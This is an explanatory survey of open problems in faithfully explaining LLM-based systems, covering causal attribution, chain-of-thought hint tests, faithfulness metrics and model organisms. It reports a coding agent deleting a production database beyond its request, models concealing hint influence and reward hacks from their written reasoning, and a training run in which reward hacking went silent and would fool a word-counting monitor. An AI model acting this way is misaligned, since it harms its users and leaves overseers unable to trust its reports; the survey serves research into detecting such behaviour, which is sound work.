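# Open problems in explaining LLM-based systems faithfully: evaluation, attribution across components and ground truth

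## What would a faithful explanation of an LLM-based system have to tell us?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Companies seldom deploy one on its own. They add standing instructions (the prompt), a search over company documents, a memory of earlier conversations, software tools that the model can call, sometimes other models, and the servers and networks that everything runs on. An LLM-based system is the whole assembly, and a component is any part of it that someone could change or replace separately. We explain such a system by stating what produced a particular behaviour, and the explanation is faithful if that is what actually produced it. Researchers can generate explanations in many ways, but they have trouble checking whether those explanations are true because they seldom have a known correct answer to compare them with.

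Many LLM-based systems are agents, which are language models that choose actions in a loop. The model calls a tool, receives the result, and chooses again. The software that runs this loop is called a harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. A run is one complete execution of the system on one task. Its transcript records messages, actions and tool results, but may omit part of what happened. The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can finish by announcing a booking when the airline's database holds no reservation.

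### A refund that goes wrong

An imaginary shop has a customer-support agent. A customer returns an opened pair of headphones that cost $80. The shop's current policy refunds half the price of opened items, so the correct refund is $40. The agent retrieves a policy document, checks its memory of the customer, calls a refund tool and reports that the matter is settled, but the customer receives $80.

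Each component could have turned $40 into $80.

| Component | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Model | It had the right policy text and overlooked the clause on opened items |
| Prompt | The developer's instructions include "when in doubt, favour the customer" |
| Retrieved document | The search returned last year's policy, which gave full refunds |
| Memory | A note from an earlier conversation promises this customer a full refund |
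| Tool | The refund tool ignored the requested amount and paid the full order price |
| Infrastructure | A network timeout caused the software to send a correct $40 request twice |

Anyone, including the agent, could write a convincing paragraph about any row of that table. If the manager asks what went wrong, the agent may well reply that it misread the policy and should have checked more carefully. That reply would be just as convincing if a broken refund tool had caused the problem.

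The transcript would narrow down the possible causes. If it shows a request for $40, the fault probably lies in the tool or the infrastructure. If it shows a request for $80, the model, the prompt, the document and the memory all remain possible causes, and several of them may have contributed. The run may also show no obvious error. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, with an early bad decision becoming visible only many steps later, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

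In a real system, the cause of a problem can lie in equally varied places. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, rather than to the model itself: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that threw away the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of its messages. An outside developer, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile audited 6,852 session files, and according to InfoQ (2026) the symptoms she described, such as a drift towards editing code before researching it, closely matched what Anthropic later confirmed. Finding the causes, however, required access to the product itself. Anthropic's engineers removed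 lines from the prompt and measured the effects, and they needed more than a week to identify the caching bug.

### Causes and interventions

Removing a line and watching what follows is an intervention, which means changing one thing in a system and observing the result. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) makes this idea precise by describing a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, each of which stands for one mechanism. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding its own equation and leaving the others unchanged. In the refund run, an investigator could replace the old policy with the current one, change nothing else, and see what the agent pays.

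Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if changing the event would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other variables held at chosen values. Halpern and Pearl illustrate the need to hold other variables fixed with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match is enough to burn the forest down, removing one changes nothing, so a test that removes only one match at a time would find that neither caused the fire. The test works only if the investigator first removes the other match. The refund run can have the same structure. Suppose the old policy and the note in memory would each have produced the $80 refund without the other. Replacing the policy alone leaves the refund at $80, so the policy's effect appears only if the note is deleted as well.

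Now suppose the forest burns only if both arsonists drop their matches. Each match is a cause, but Halpern and Pearl hold that under reasonable assumptions neither arsonist alone explains the fire, because naming one would only prompt a search for the other. They define an explanation as a fact that the person asking does not yet know for certain and that would, if true, be an actual cause. The explanation of an event therefore depends on what the person asking already knows. A manager who already knows that the search index is out of date learns nothing from being told so, and will want to know why the agent did not notice the date on the document.

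What an explanation has to tell us also depends on the comparison the person has in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed work from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else. The answer to "Why $80 instead of $40?" may be the old policy. The answer to "Why $80 instead of a call to a human colleague?" is whatever rule governs when the agent hands a case over. Miller also found that people pick one or two causes out of a very large number and that biases affect the choice. Explanations normally leave causes out, so a short one can be faithful as long as the causes it names were at work.

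Attribution is more limited than explanation. It assigns all or part of an outcome to inputs, components or steps. "The retrieved document, step 2" is an attribution. It becomes an explanation for the manager once it includes enough of the mechanism to show how the document led to the payment.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for the distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge will act on it.

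In April 2026, for example, the coding agent Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The founder asked the agent to explain itself. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes the reply, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive action nobody requested. The cloud provider, Railway, described additional causes in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: the agent had found an access token that opened the customer's entire account, and the deletion command it used took effect at once, although the same action on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The quoted reply mentions neither. Parts of it may be accurate, but we cannot tell which from its wording, since a model can write such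 an apology from the conversation so far, which by then included the news that the database was gone.

Jacovi and Goldberg drew strict rules from their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already understand the model and can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Researchers also should not score explanations against human labels of the right reasons, because those labels record what the model should have relied on, not what it did rely on. An auditor makes this mistake by marking "outdated policy" as the correct explanation of the $80 refund because it is the most glaring fault in the transcript.

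They also rejected usefulness as a test. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it and would perform better, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position for agents in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. They would judge an explanation more by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures than by how accurately it represents a model's internals. The two positions overlap, because an explanation's usefulness can be evidence of its faithfulness. If a manager replaces the old policy because an explanation identified it as the cause, and the overpayments stop, that intervention is some evidence that the explanation was faithful. The evidence is weak if the repair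 would have worked whatever the cause. A fixed limit of $40 on refunds for these headphones, for example, would prevent the overpayment whether the document, the memory or the model caused it.

Agents add a complication, because an explanation can be true to several different things. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) scores written accounts of agent runs on whether they match a structured report of the run and whether they match the original record, with human annotators judging the second. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection has little force here, since people can compare an account with a log. But a perfect match doesn't establish what caused the agent's actions. For example, "The agent read the policy and then issued the refund" may match the transcript exactly whether or not the policy influenced the amount.

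Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that no explanation could be completely faithful, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong on some input. They called for measuring faithfulness by degree, to show how far a method can be trusted, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input.

### Three questions that sound alike

"Why did the agent refund $80?" can mean at least three things.

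Someone may want to know why, in a single call, the model wrote a request for $80 given all the text in front of it. A correct answer identifies the parts of the text that the model relied on, and perhaps the processing inside the model that led from them to the number. It should also correctly predict that deleting a sentence that supposedly mattered will change the amount the model writes. Such an answer can be right and still not explain the wrong payment. If the model requested $40 and the network sent the request twice, the model's output would not reveal the loss.

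The shop's manager more likely wants to know what caused this failure. That question concerns a single run, and any component could be responsible. A correct answer names the event, or combination of events, without which the agent would have paid $40. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input, a single rerun with the current policy proves little. If the agent overpaid in six out of ten reruns with the old policy and in one out of twenty with the new one, the document clearly makes a difference, but there is still some chance that this particular run would have gone wrong anyway. The answer also depends on a standard of success, which can itself be wrong. Anthropic recounts how Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. There may also be more than one correct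 answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several attributions of the same failed run can be valid, even when they name different steps.

An engineer deciding what to repair first needs to know how much each component contributes on average across many runs. A correct answer is a set of numbers measured on a stated collection of tasks, with a stated replacement for each component. For example, updating the search index might cut overpayments from six in a hundred to two. One common way to calculate these contributions is the Shapley value, which is a component's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the components could be added.

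*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can differ from a diagnosis. The researchers had a second language model check transcripts of an agent's runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks for six kinds of fault, without telling it which runs had succeeded. It found that the agent had lost track of the state of the task, such as which booking the customer wanted to change, in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the presence or absence of each fault and computed Shapley-based importance scores. State tracking ranked second, just behind alignment with the customer's intent.

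This is useful to the engineer but doesn't settle why the manager's one run failed. The percentages are consistent with 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. Under the first set of counts, nine runs failed without losing track of the state, and six lost track but still succeeded. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that the scores explain their statistical model's predictions and do not establish what caused a specific run to fail. They prefer to diagnose each run by its fault marks. These marks identify what went wrong in a run, but the six successes carry the same mark, so finding the fault in a failed run is a reason to suspect it but doesn't show that it caused the failure.

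### From the model to the system

Most explanation methods were developed to explain a single output. In *From Models to Systems*, a survey of explanation methods for models that use tools, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that this is no longer enough. They propose moving from explanations of a single, self-contained model to explanations of the system, including which tools it uses, how it uses them, and how the tools' execution traces causally influence its behaviour.

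A faithful explanation of the refund has to include which policy the search returned, what the memory contained, what amount the agent requested and what the tool did with it. It also has to include how each of these affected what came next. Good logging can supply the first part, but the effects are harder to establish, because a log shows that the search returned the old policy before the refund but not whether the refund depended on it.

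Explaining a failure of the whole system also means considering more possible causes than the model alone. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sorts failures into nine categories, only one of which is the agent. Others cover the authority people have delegated to the agent, its environment, and the evaluator that judged the run a failure. If two source systems have conflicting records of whether a parcel left the warehouse, the method lets investigators leave the case contested instead of having to decide whether the agent was at fault.

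Three problems make it hard to explain an LLM-based system faithfully. First, ground truth is missing. In the case study of a web-browsing agent in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), nothing indicated which input the agent had relied on for a given decision. Second, credit is hard to divide among interacting parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that harm can arise from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Third, evaluation is so weak that a complete trace can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation," as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it.

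## Can a model's own explanation be tested for faithfulness?

The simplest way to find out why a language model did something is to ask it. The answer takes seconds, costs almost nothing and is in plain language, so the shop's manager can read it without knowing how the model works. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so an explanation often exists before anyone asks for one. In the refund run, it might read, "The policy gives full refunds on returns, the headphones cost $80, so the refund is $80."

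A model writes its explanation through the same process that produced its behaviour, choosing each word based on the words before it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this process gives the model no information about how it made its earlier prediction, so genuine introspection is unlikely. They add that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision. The explanation may still be true. A chain of thought, for example, can influence the answer because the model reads it while writing the answer. Researchers therefore treat the explanation as a hypothesis and check it against what the model does.

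### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced the answer. A faithful chain of thought should then acknowledge the hint, so the model's score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges it.

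In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models followed planted biases without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Some hints were claims that a professor favoured an option or that the model had chosen it before. Others placed the supposed answer in data attached to the question. The models' scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

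The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The counts alone don't establish suppression, because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. The counts do show that a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

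A hint test covers only the influences someone thought to plant, and its results may not carry over from one kind of hint to another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An engineer could plant a note in the refund agent's memory and measure how often the agent reports such notes. That would be useful, but it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had relied on the old policy when it refunded too much for the headphones.

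### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement

Researchers also have to decide whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint, but they can't read tens of thousands of them. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the automatic classifier used instead. Young ran three classifiers on 10,276 cases in which one of the 12 models had switched to the hinted answer. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then had three language models vote on the cases without a match. The third was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

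| Hint | Word search | Word search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion (sycophancy) | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer (consistency) | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in attached data (metadata) | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unethical information | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

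The figures are the shares of cases that each classifier marked as faithful. For the professor's opinion, the panel and Sonnet agreed in 56.5% of cases, compared with about 54% expected by chance. In 883 of the disagreements, the panel found the text faithful and Sonnet did not. The reverse happened in only 2.

In a typical example from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis of the chemistry also gives B. The word search marks the text as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet marks it as unfaithful because it reads the mention as incidental to an independent analysis, not as a reason for the answer. The word search measures whether the model mentioned the hint, and Sonnet judges whether the model described its answer as depending on the hint.

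Young considers both readings defensible and doesn't name a correct classifier. But in this example the experiment supports the stricter label. The model chose B only after the hint appeared, so its account of an independent analysis that happened to agree with the professor is probably misleading. Sonnet isn't always the stricter classifier. When a model wrote that D best fitted "the expected format", Sonnet counted the phrase as an implicit reference to the attached data, which the word search had missed.

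The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the panel, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the panel to third under Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Sonnet. Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for it, but their study also used different prompts and a different model version. Young recommends that researchers publish a range from several classifiers and the exact method behind each. A range conveys the uncertainty better than a single number, but the true rate could still lie outside it, since Young had no human labels to compare the classifiers with and all three saw only the text.

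### Editing the reasoning

Another family of tests changes the chain of thought itself and observes whether the answer follows. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, describe four such edits, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- Cut the reasoning off early and make the model answer at once.
- Insert a mistake and let the model continue from there.
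- Replace the reasoning with dots.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning.

If the model relied on its reasoning, the first three edits should change its answer, so an unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. The last edit should not change the answer, because a model that relies on the meaning of its reasoning should reach the same answer from a paraphrase.

In the refund run, an engineer could change the headphones' price to $60 in one line of the agent's reasoning. If the agent then requests $60, it used the written price. If it still requests $80, it must have taken the amount from somewhere else, perhaps straight from the order record.

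These tests check whether the model used its written reasoning, but reasoning that the model used does not always explain the answer. Suppose a note in memory promises the customer a full refund, and the note leads the model to write an argument from the policy that ends in $80. Cutting off the argument may well change the amount, so the reasoning passes the test even though it never mentions the note. The opposite error arises with easy questions. A model that can answer correctly with or without its written steps will fail the test, even if those steps accurately describe how it reaches the answer internally. The tests also cannot be applied to an explanation that the model writes afterwards, because changing that explanation cannot change a refund that has already been paid.

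### Comparing the reasons given with the causes

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test explanations by working out which parts of the question change the answer, and then counting how often the model cites those parts. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5, an old model by now, 100 times to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but none mentioned gender.

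The method turns this comparison into a score in four steps.

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the applicants' ages and genders, and suggests other values for each.
2. The second model rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers then sample several answers from the model under test to both versions.
3. They measure how far each change shifts the distribution of answers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. In the nursing example, swapping the genders gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.
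4. They count how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which for gender was never, and calculate the correlation between effects and citations across all the concepts in the question.

A correlation near 1 means the model most often cites the concepts that most affect its answers. Sampling enough answers to every variant of every question would require many model calls, so Matton and colleagues fit a statistical model that pools information across a set of questions. It assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. Using this method, they found that some explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet misrepresented which medical evidence had affected the answers.

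The method identifies what the explanations leave out, which a single overall rate cannot do. A manager who learns that a model's explanations omit the influence of gender can stop using the model to compare men with women, and may still trust it elsewhere. But the score ignores the direction of an effect. If a model cites an applicant's age as an advantage when it counted against her, the citation and the effect still match. The correlation also ignores the overall rate of citation, so explanations that mention every concept half as often as they should can get a perfect score. The method also requires concepts that researchers can change one at a time. An applicant's gender is easy to change in two lines of text, but a customer's purchase history is harder to change without also changing what a reader would infer about the customer's income.

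### Predicting what the model will do next

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. Zaman and Srivastava measure it as the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. Suppose the refund agent explains that it refunds the full price of any returned item. An observer who believes this will predict a $50 refund for an opened speaker that cost $50. If such explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 50% to 80%, the score is 0.3.

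The subtraction corrects for the fact that an observer can often guess the behaviour from general knowledge. It doesn't correct for an explanation that gives the answer away. "I chose B because B is correct" lets anyone predict B but explains nothing, so a good test uses new cases. Even on new cases, an explanation can predict well for the wrong reason. If every customer with a promise in memory had also bought headphones, an explanation that cited the headphones would predict every overpayment until a customer with a promise returned a speaker.

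### Testing the tests

Each of these methods produces a score, and researchers need evidence that the score tracks faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava looked for such evidence by constructing cases where they knew which of two explanations was faithful.

The researchers made two altered copies of the same language model. In one illustration, the first copy treats Berlin as the capital of France and the second treats London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful to the first copy but not the second, and the reverse is true of "No, because London is the capital." The researchers gave a faithfulness metric the first copy and both explanations and recorded whether it scored the Berlin explanation higher. They call the share of such pairs that a metric ranks correctly its causal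 diagnosticity, which would be 50% for random guessing.

They applied this procedure to seven metrics on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects, and answering multi-step reasoning questions. The metrics included simulatability and the four edits to the reasoning. Another metric inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the new word. The last, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. All seven often failed to beat random guessing. Metrics that gave a graded score did better than those that gave only a yes or no. This may be partly because the scoring formula, as written, counts a tie as a failure, and yes-or-no metrics will tie often.

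These results are a serious problem for the metrics, although they depend on whether the alterations worked. In the main experiments, the researchers altered the models by stating the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations to match. If a copy ignored the false fact and answered no for some other reason, neither explanation was faithful to it, so there was no difference in faithfulness to detect. The two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, are also small and date from 2024. The metrics could do better on current models, but users would need evidence of that before relying on the scores. Researchers can also create an answer key more directly, by training a model to follow a known rule.

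In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes another framework for checking such metrics, Sun (2026) concludes that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks. The hint test measures whether an explanation discloses one planted influence, the editing tests measure whether the model uses the steps it wrote, and simulatability measures how well the explanation helps predict the model's outputs. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another, which fits Sun's conclusion, and no single test is enough to establish faithfulness.

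### What happens when training reaches the text

In reinforcement learning, models attempt tasks and a grader rewards good results. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut, called a reward hack, that earns the reward without doing the task properly. For example, it may write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. In one run at Google, the training acted on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

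Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this run, which was small and not part of any production model. During the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the decline.

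If hacks increased in line with those features of the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacking would have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

When a chain of thought doesn't mention a shortcut, someone who reads only the text can't tell whether the model took none or took one without saying so. Google could estimate the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned because the solutions themselves contained signs of hacking. A hint test also provides evidence from outside the chain of thought, since the researcher knows that the answer changed when the hint appeared. The test becomes less reliable if a developer trains the model to score well on it. Under the word search, a model could earn almost full marks by writing "the professor suggested"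 whenever a professor appears in the question, without revealing any more about how the professor's opinion affected its answer.

Models can learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them even when developers don't train on the written reasoning. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Some models can also control their written reasoning unusually well. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still outscores all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. The ability doesn't show that the model hides anything, but it makes the written reasoning weaker evidence by itself.

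### Do the tests suit self-explanations at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that changing a model's input and observing its output, as most of the tests above do, is the wrong way to test whether its explanation is faithful. Such tests depend on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models violate all three.

These tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A language model can give different answers to an identical input, so a change between two runs may be due to chance. Matton and colleagues address this by sampling repeatedly and comparing the distributions of answers. Young used settings that make outputs as repeatable as possible. This removes most of the randomness between runs, but it doesn't show that the answer would have stayed the same if Young had added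 an irrelevant sentence instead of the hint.

Herrewijnen and colleagues next object that the tests assume a model treats similar inputs similarly unless its reasoning differs, yet deleting a comma can change a language model's answer. A researcher can address this by adding a control. If a hint moves 30% of answers to the hinted option and a meaningless sentence of the same length moves 4% there, the hint's content probably accounts for most of that shift. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose something close to this when they ask researchers to measure sensitivity to wording separately. Their objection is a good reason to distrust tests without a control, but it doesn't rule out testing.

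Their third objection, which is harder to answer, is that the tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, while a model may have several sufficient reasons for the same answer. It can also draw on what it learned in training, and may still predict that a review is positive after every positive word has been removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that the test may have worked here, by exposing an explanation that cited the wrong source. But when either of two causes would have been enough, as with the two arsonists, removing one changes nothing, and the test wrongly counts a true explanation that cites it as unfaithful. Repeated sampling doesn't help. The researcher has to change several factors together, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional factor. Matton and colleagues define the effect of a concept by changing that concept alone, so their method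 has this weakness too.

Altered inputs can also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, or can contain patterns that it exploits. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate whether self-explanations help people make good decisions, in addition to whether they are faithful. They don't propose the first evaluation as a substitute for the second, because in their view nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The shop's manager therefore still needs a test of faithfulness before changing the search index based on the agent's explanation.

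### Explanations written by agents

An agent can also explain a different model. It chooses among standard explanation tools, runs them and describes the results in prose. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such explanations. The benchmark allows a stricter test than most because the researchers can put the model being explained into any situation and see what it does.

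The models to be explained play Crafter, a computer game in which a character gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. Kim and colleagues trained one model to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Each of the benchmark's 41 scenarios combines one of these models with a moment in the game and a question, such as why the model is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. General knowledge of the game isn't enough to answer well, because the three models were trained with different rewards.

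To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each one specifies a change to the game and the action the player should take if the explanation is right. Software makes the change, runs the player and compares its action with the prediction. The score is the share of correct predictions. Because software, not the language model, checks the predictions, this method avoids the disagreement among judges that Young found.

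Ordinary agents scored poorly for faithfulness. Two versions that called the tools and summarised their output scored 0.17 and 0.18, although a language model rated their prose at 0.98 or higher for both fluency and relevance. A plain dashboard of tool outputs scored 0.20 for faithfulness and 0.26 for fluency, so the agents made the material far more readable but no more faithful. A version instructed to reflect on its draft before finishing it also scored 0.18 for faithfulness.

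Kim and colleagues then had the agent test its own draft, a method they call FAX. The agent splits the draft into separate claims and picks out those that rest on unreliable tools or on its own general knowledge. It runs up to three checks on the player for each of these claims. If the draft attributes the stone pickaxe to a plan to gather iron, the agent can remove the iron from the game and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the agent deletes or rewrites the claim. It leaves out claims it can't settle, or marks them as uncertain. The average score rose to 0.46, and to 0.54 on "why" questions. The explanations were about as informative as before, so the higher scores didn't come from saying less.

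The gain is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.04. However, FAX checks its claims by editing the state of the game, and the benchmark scores them in the same way, so some of the improvement may come from writing claims in a form that suits the benchmark. The predictions also differ between explanations, and an explanation that covers only simple behaviour may face easier ones. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against reading 0.46 as the share of true statements. Even with the extra step, more than half of the predictions were wrong, although the agent could query the players as often as it liked. An agent that explains why a customer received $80 last Tuesday can seldom rerun the events that led to the payment.

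## Can ground truth be created by training a known reason into a model?

Zaman and Srivastava created their ground truth by stating a false fact in the prompt, which left some doubt about whether the model had used it. Researchers can instead train a reason into the model and check that the model acts on it, though getting ground truth from people is an older and easier method.

### Why human reasons are the wrong answer key

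An annotator reads a film review labeled "positive" and marks the words that justify the label, such as "great movie". According to *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), the usual practice is to treat these marked passages, or rationales, as ground truth and to measure an explanation's plausibility by how well it agrees with them.

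Agreement with human rationales measures only plausibility. A rationale records why a person would call a review positive, but the model may have relied on the "9/10" in the last line, or on the name of a director whose films usually get good reviews. If it relied on the director's name, an explanation that correctly named the director would score zero, and one that highlighted "great movie" would get full marks. Jacovi and Goldberg add that we need explanations of wrong predictions as much as of right ones. If a model calls a hostile review positive, no annotator can mark the words that justify it. Training a model to imitate human explanations doesn't help either, because it teaches the model to sound convincing without guaranteeing that its explanations are faithful.

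People's rationales may not record their actual reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

### From compiled programs to model organisms

The alternative is to build a reason into a model and see whether an explanation method finds it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. The compiler uses the program to set the network's weights, the numbers that training normally sets. One example program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks each letter as "x" or not, and a later layer averages the marks. The program specifies these steps, so the researchers know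 what each part of the network does.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting network to make it more realistic. It still sorted almost perfectly, but it encoded the positions differently from the original program, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. They recommended treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for explanation methods. The programs were also hard to write, and *TracrBench* (2024) used language models to produce most of its 121 programs.

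In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural-looking networks, 86 in all, to follow known circuits, the sets of internal parts that carry out a task. During training, they replaced the activity of one part of the circuit with its activity on a different input, and penalised the network unless its output changed as the known circuit predicted. They did the same to parts outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, a network could give the right answers while doing some of the work outside the known circuit.

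These networks each perform one small task. Recent benchmarks instead use model organisms, which are full language models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, many of them also trained not to confess. Model organisms are more realistic than compiled networks, but researchers know less about how they work. They know which behaviour they trained in and can check that it appears, but unlike with a compiled network, they don't know how the weights produce it.

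### Finding a hidden rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted decision rules in 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In one scenario the model reads a description of a car with ten fields, such as brand, price and fuel economy, and answers yes or no to buying it. The rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A made-up tree with two fields might look like this:

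- Is the car used?
  - Yes: buy it if the price is below $50,000.
  - No: buy it if the price is $55,000 or more.

The rule doesn't have to be sensible, because software picks the fields and the answers at random. The experiment then runs in four steps.

1. The researchers fine-tune the model, which means training an existing model further, on 100,000 car descriptions with the answers that the tree gives. They keep models that follow the tree on more than 95% of new descriptions.
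2. An investigator sees ten descriptions with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool.
3. The investigator, a language model (GPT-5.1), writes down its best guess at the rule.
4. Another language model (GPT-4.1) applies that guess to 90 further descriptions. The score is the share of the organism's decisions that it predicts correctly.

The researchers also controlled what reasons, if any, the organisms give for their answers. A third of the organisms learned to answer only yes or no. Another third learned to add the true reason, so a new BMW at $50,000 would get "no, because condition = New and price < 55,000". The rest learned to add a false reason based on fields that the rule ignores, such as the brand.

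This control matters because an investigator who can learn the rule by asking the model doesn't need to look inside it. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new description and Y the model's decision on it. Adding W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ),

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If the tool reveals nothing new, the gain is zero. If it reveals 0.02 nats (a unit of information), even a perfect investigator gains no more than 10 percentage points.

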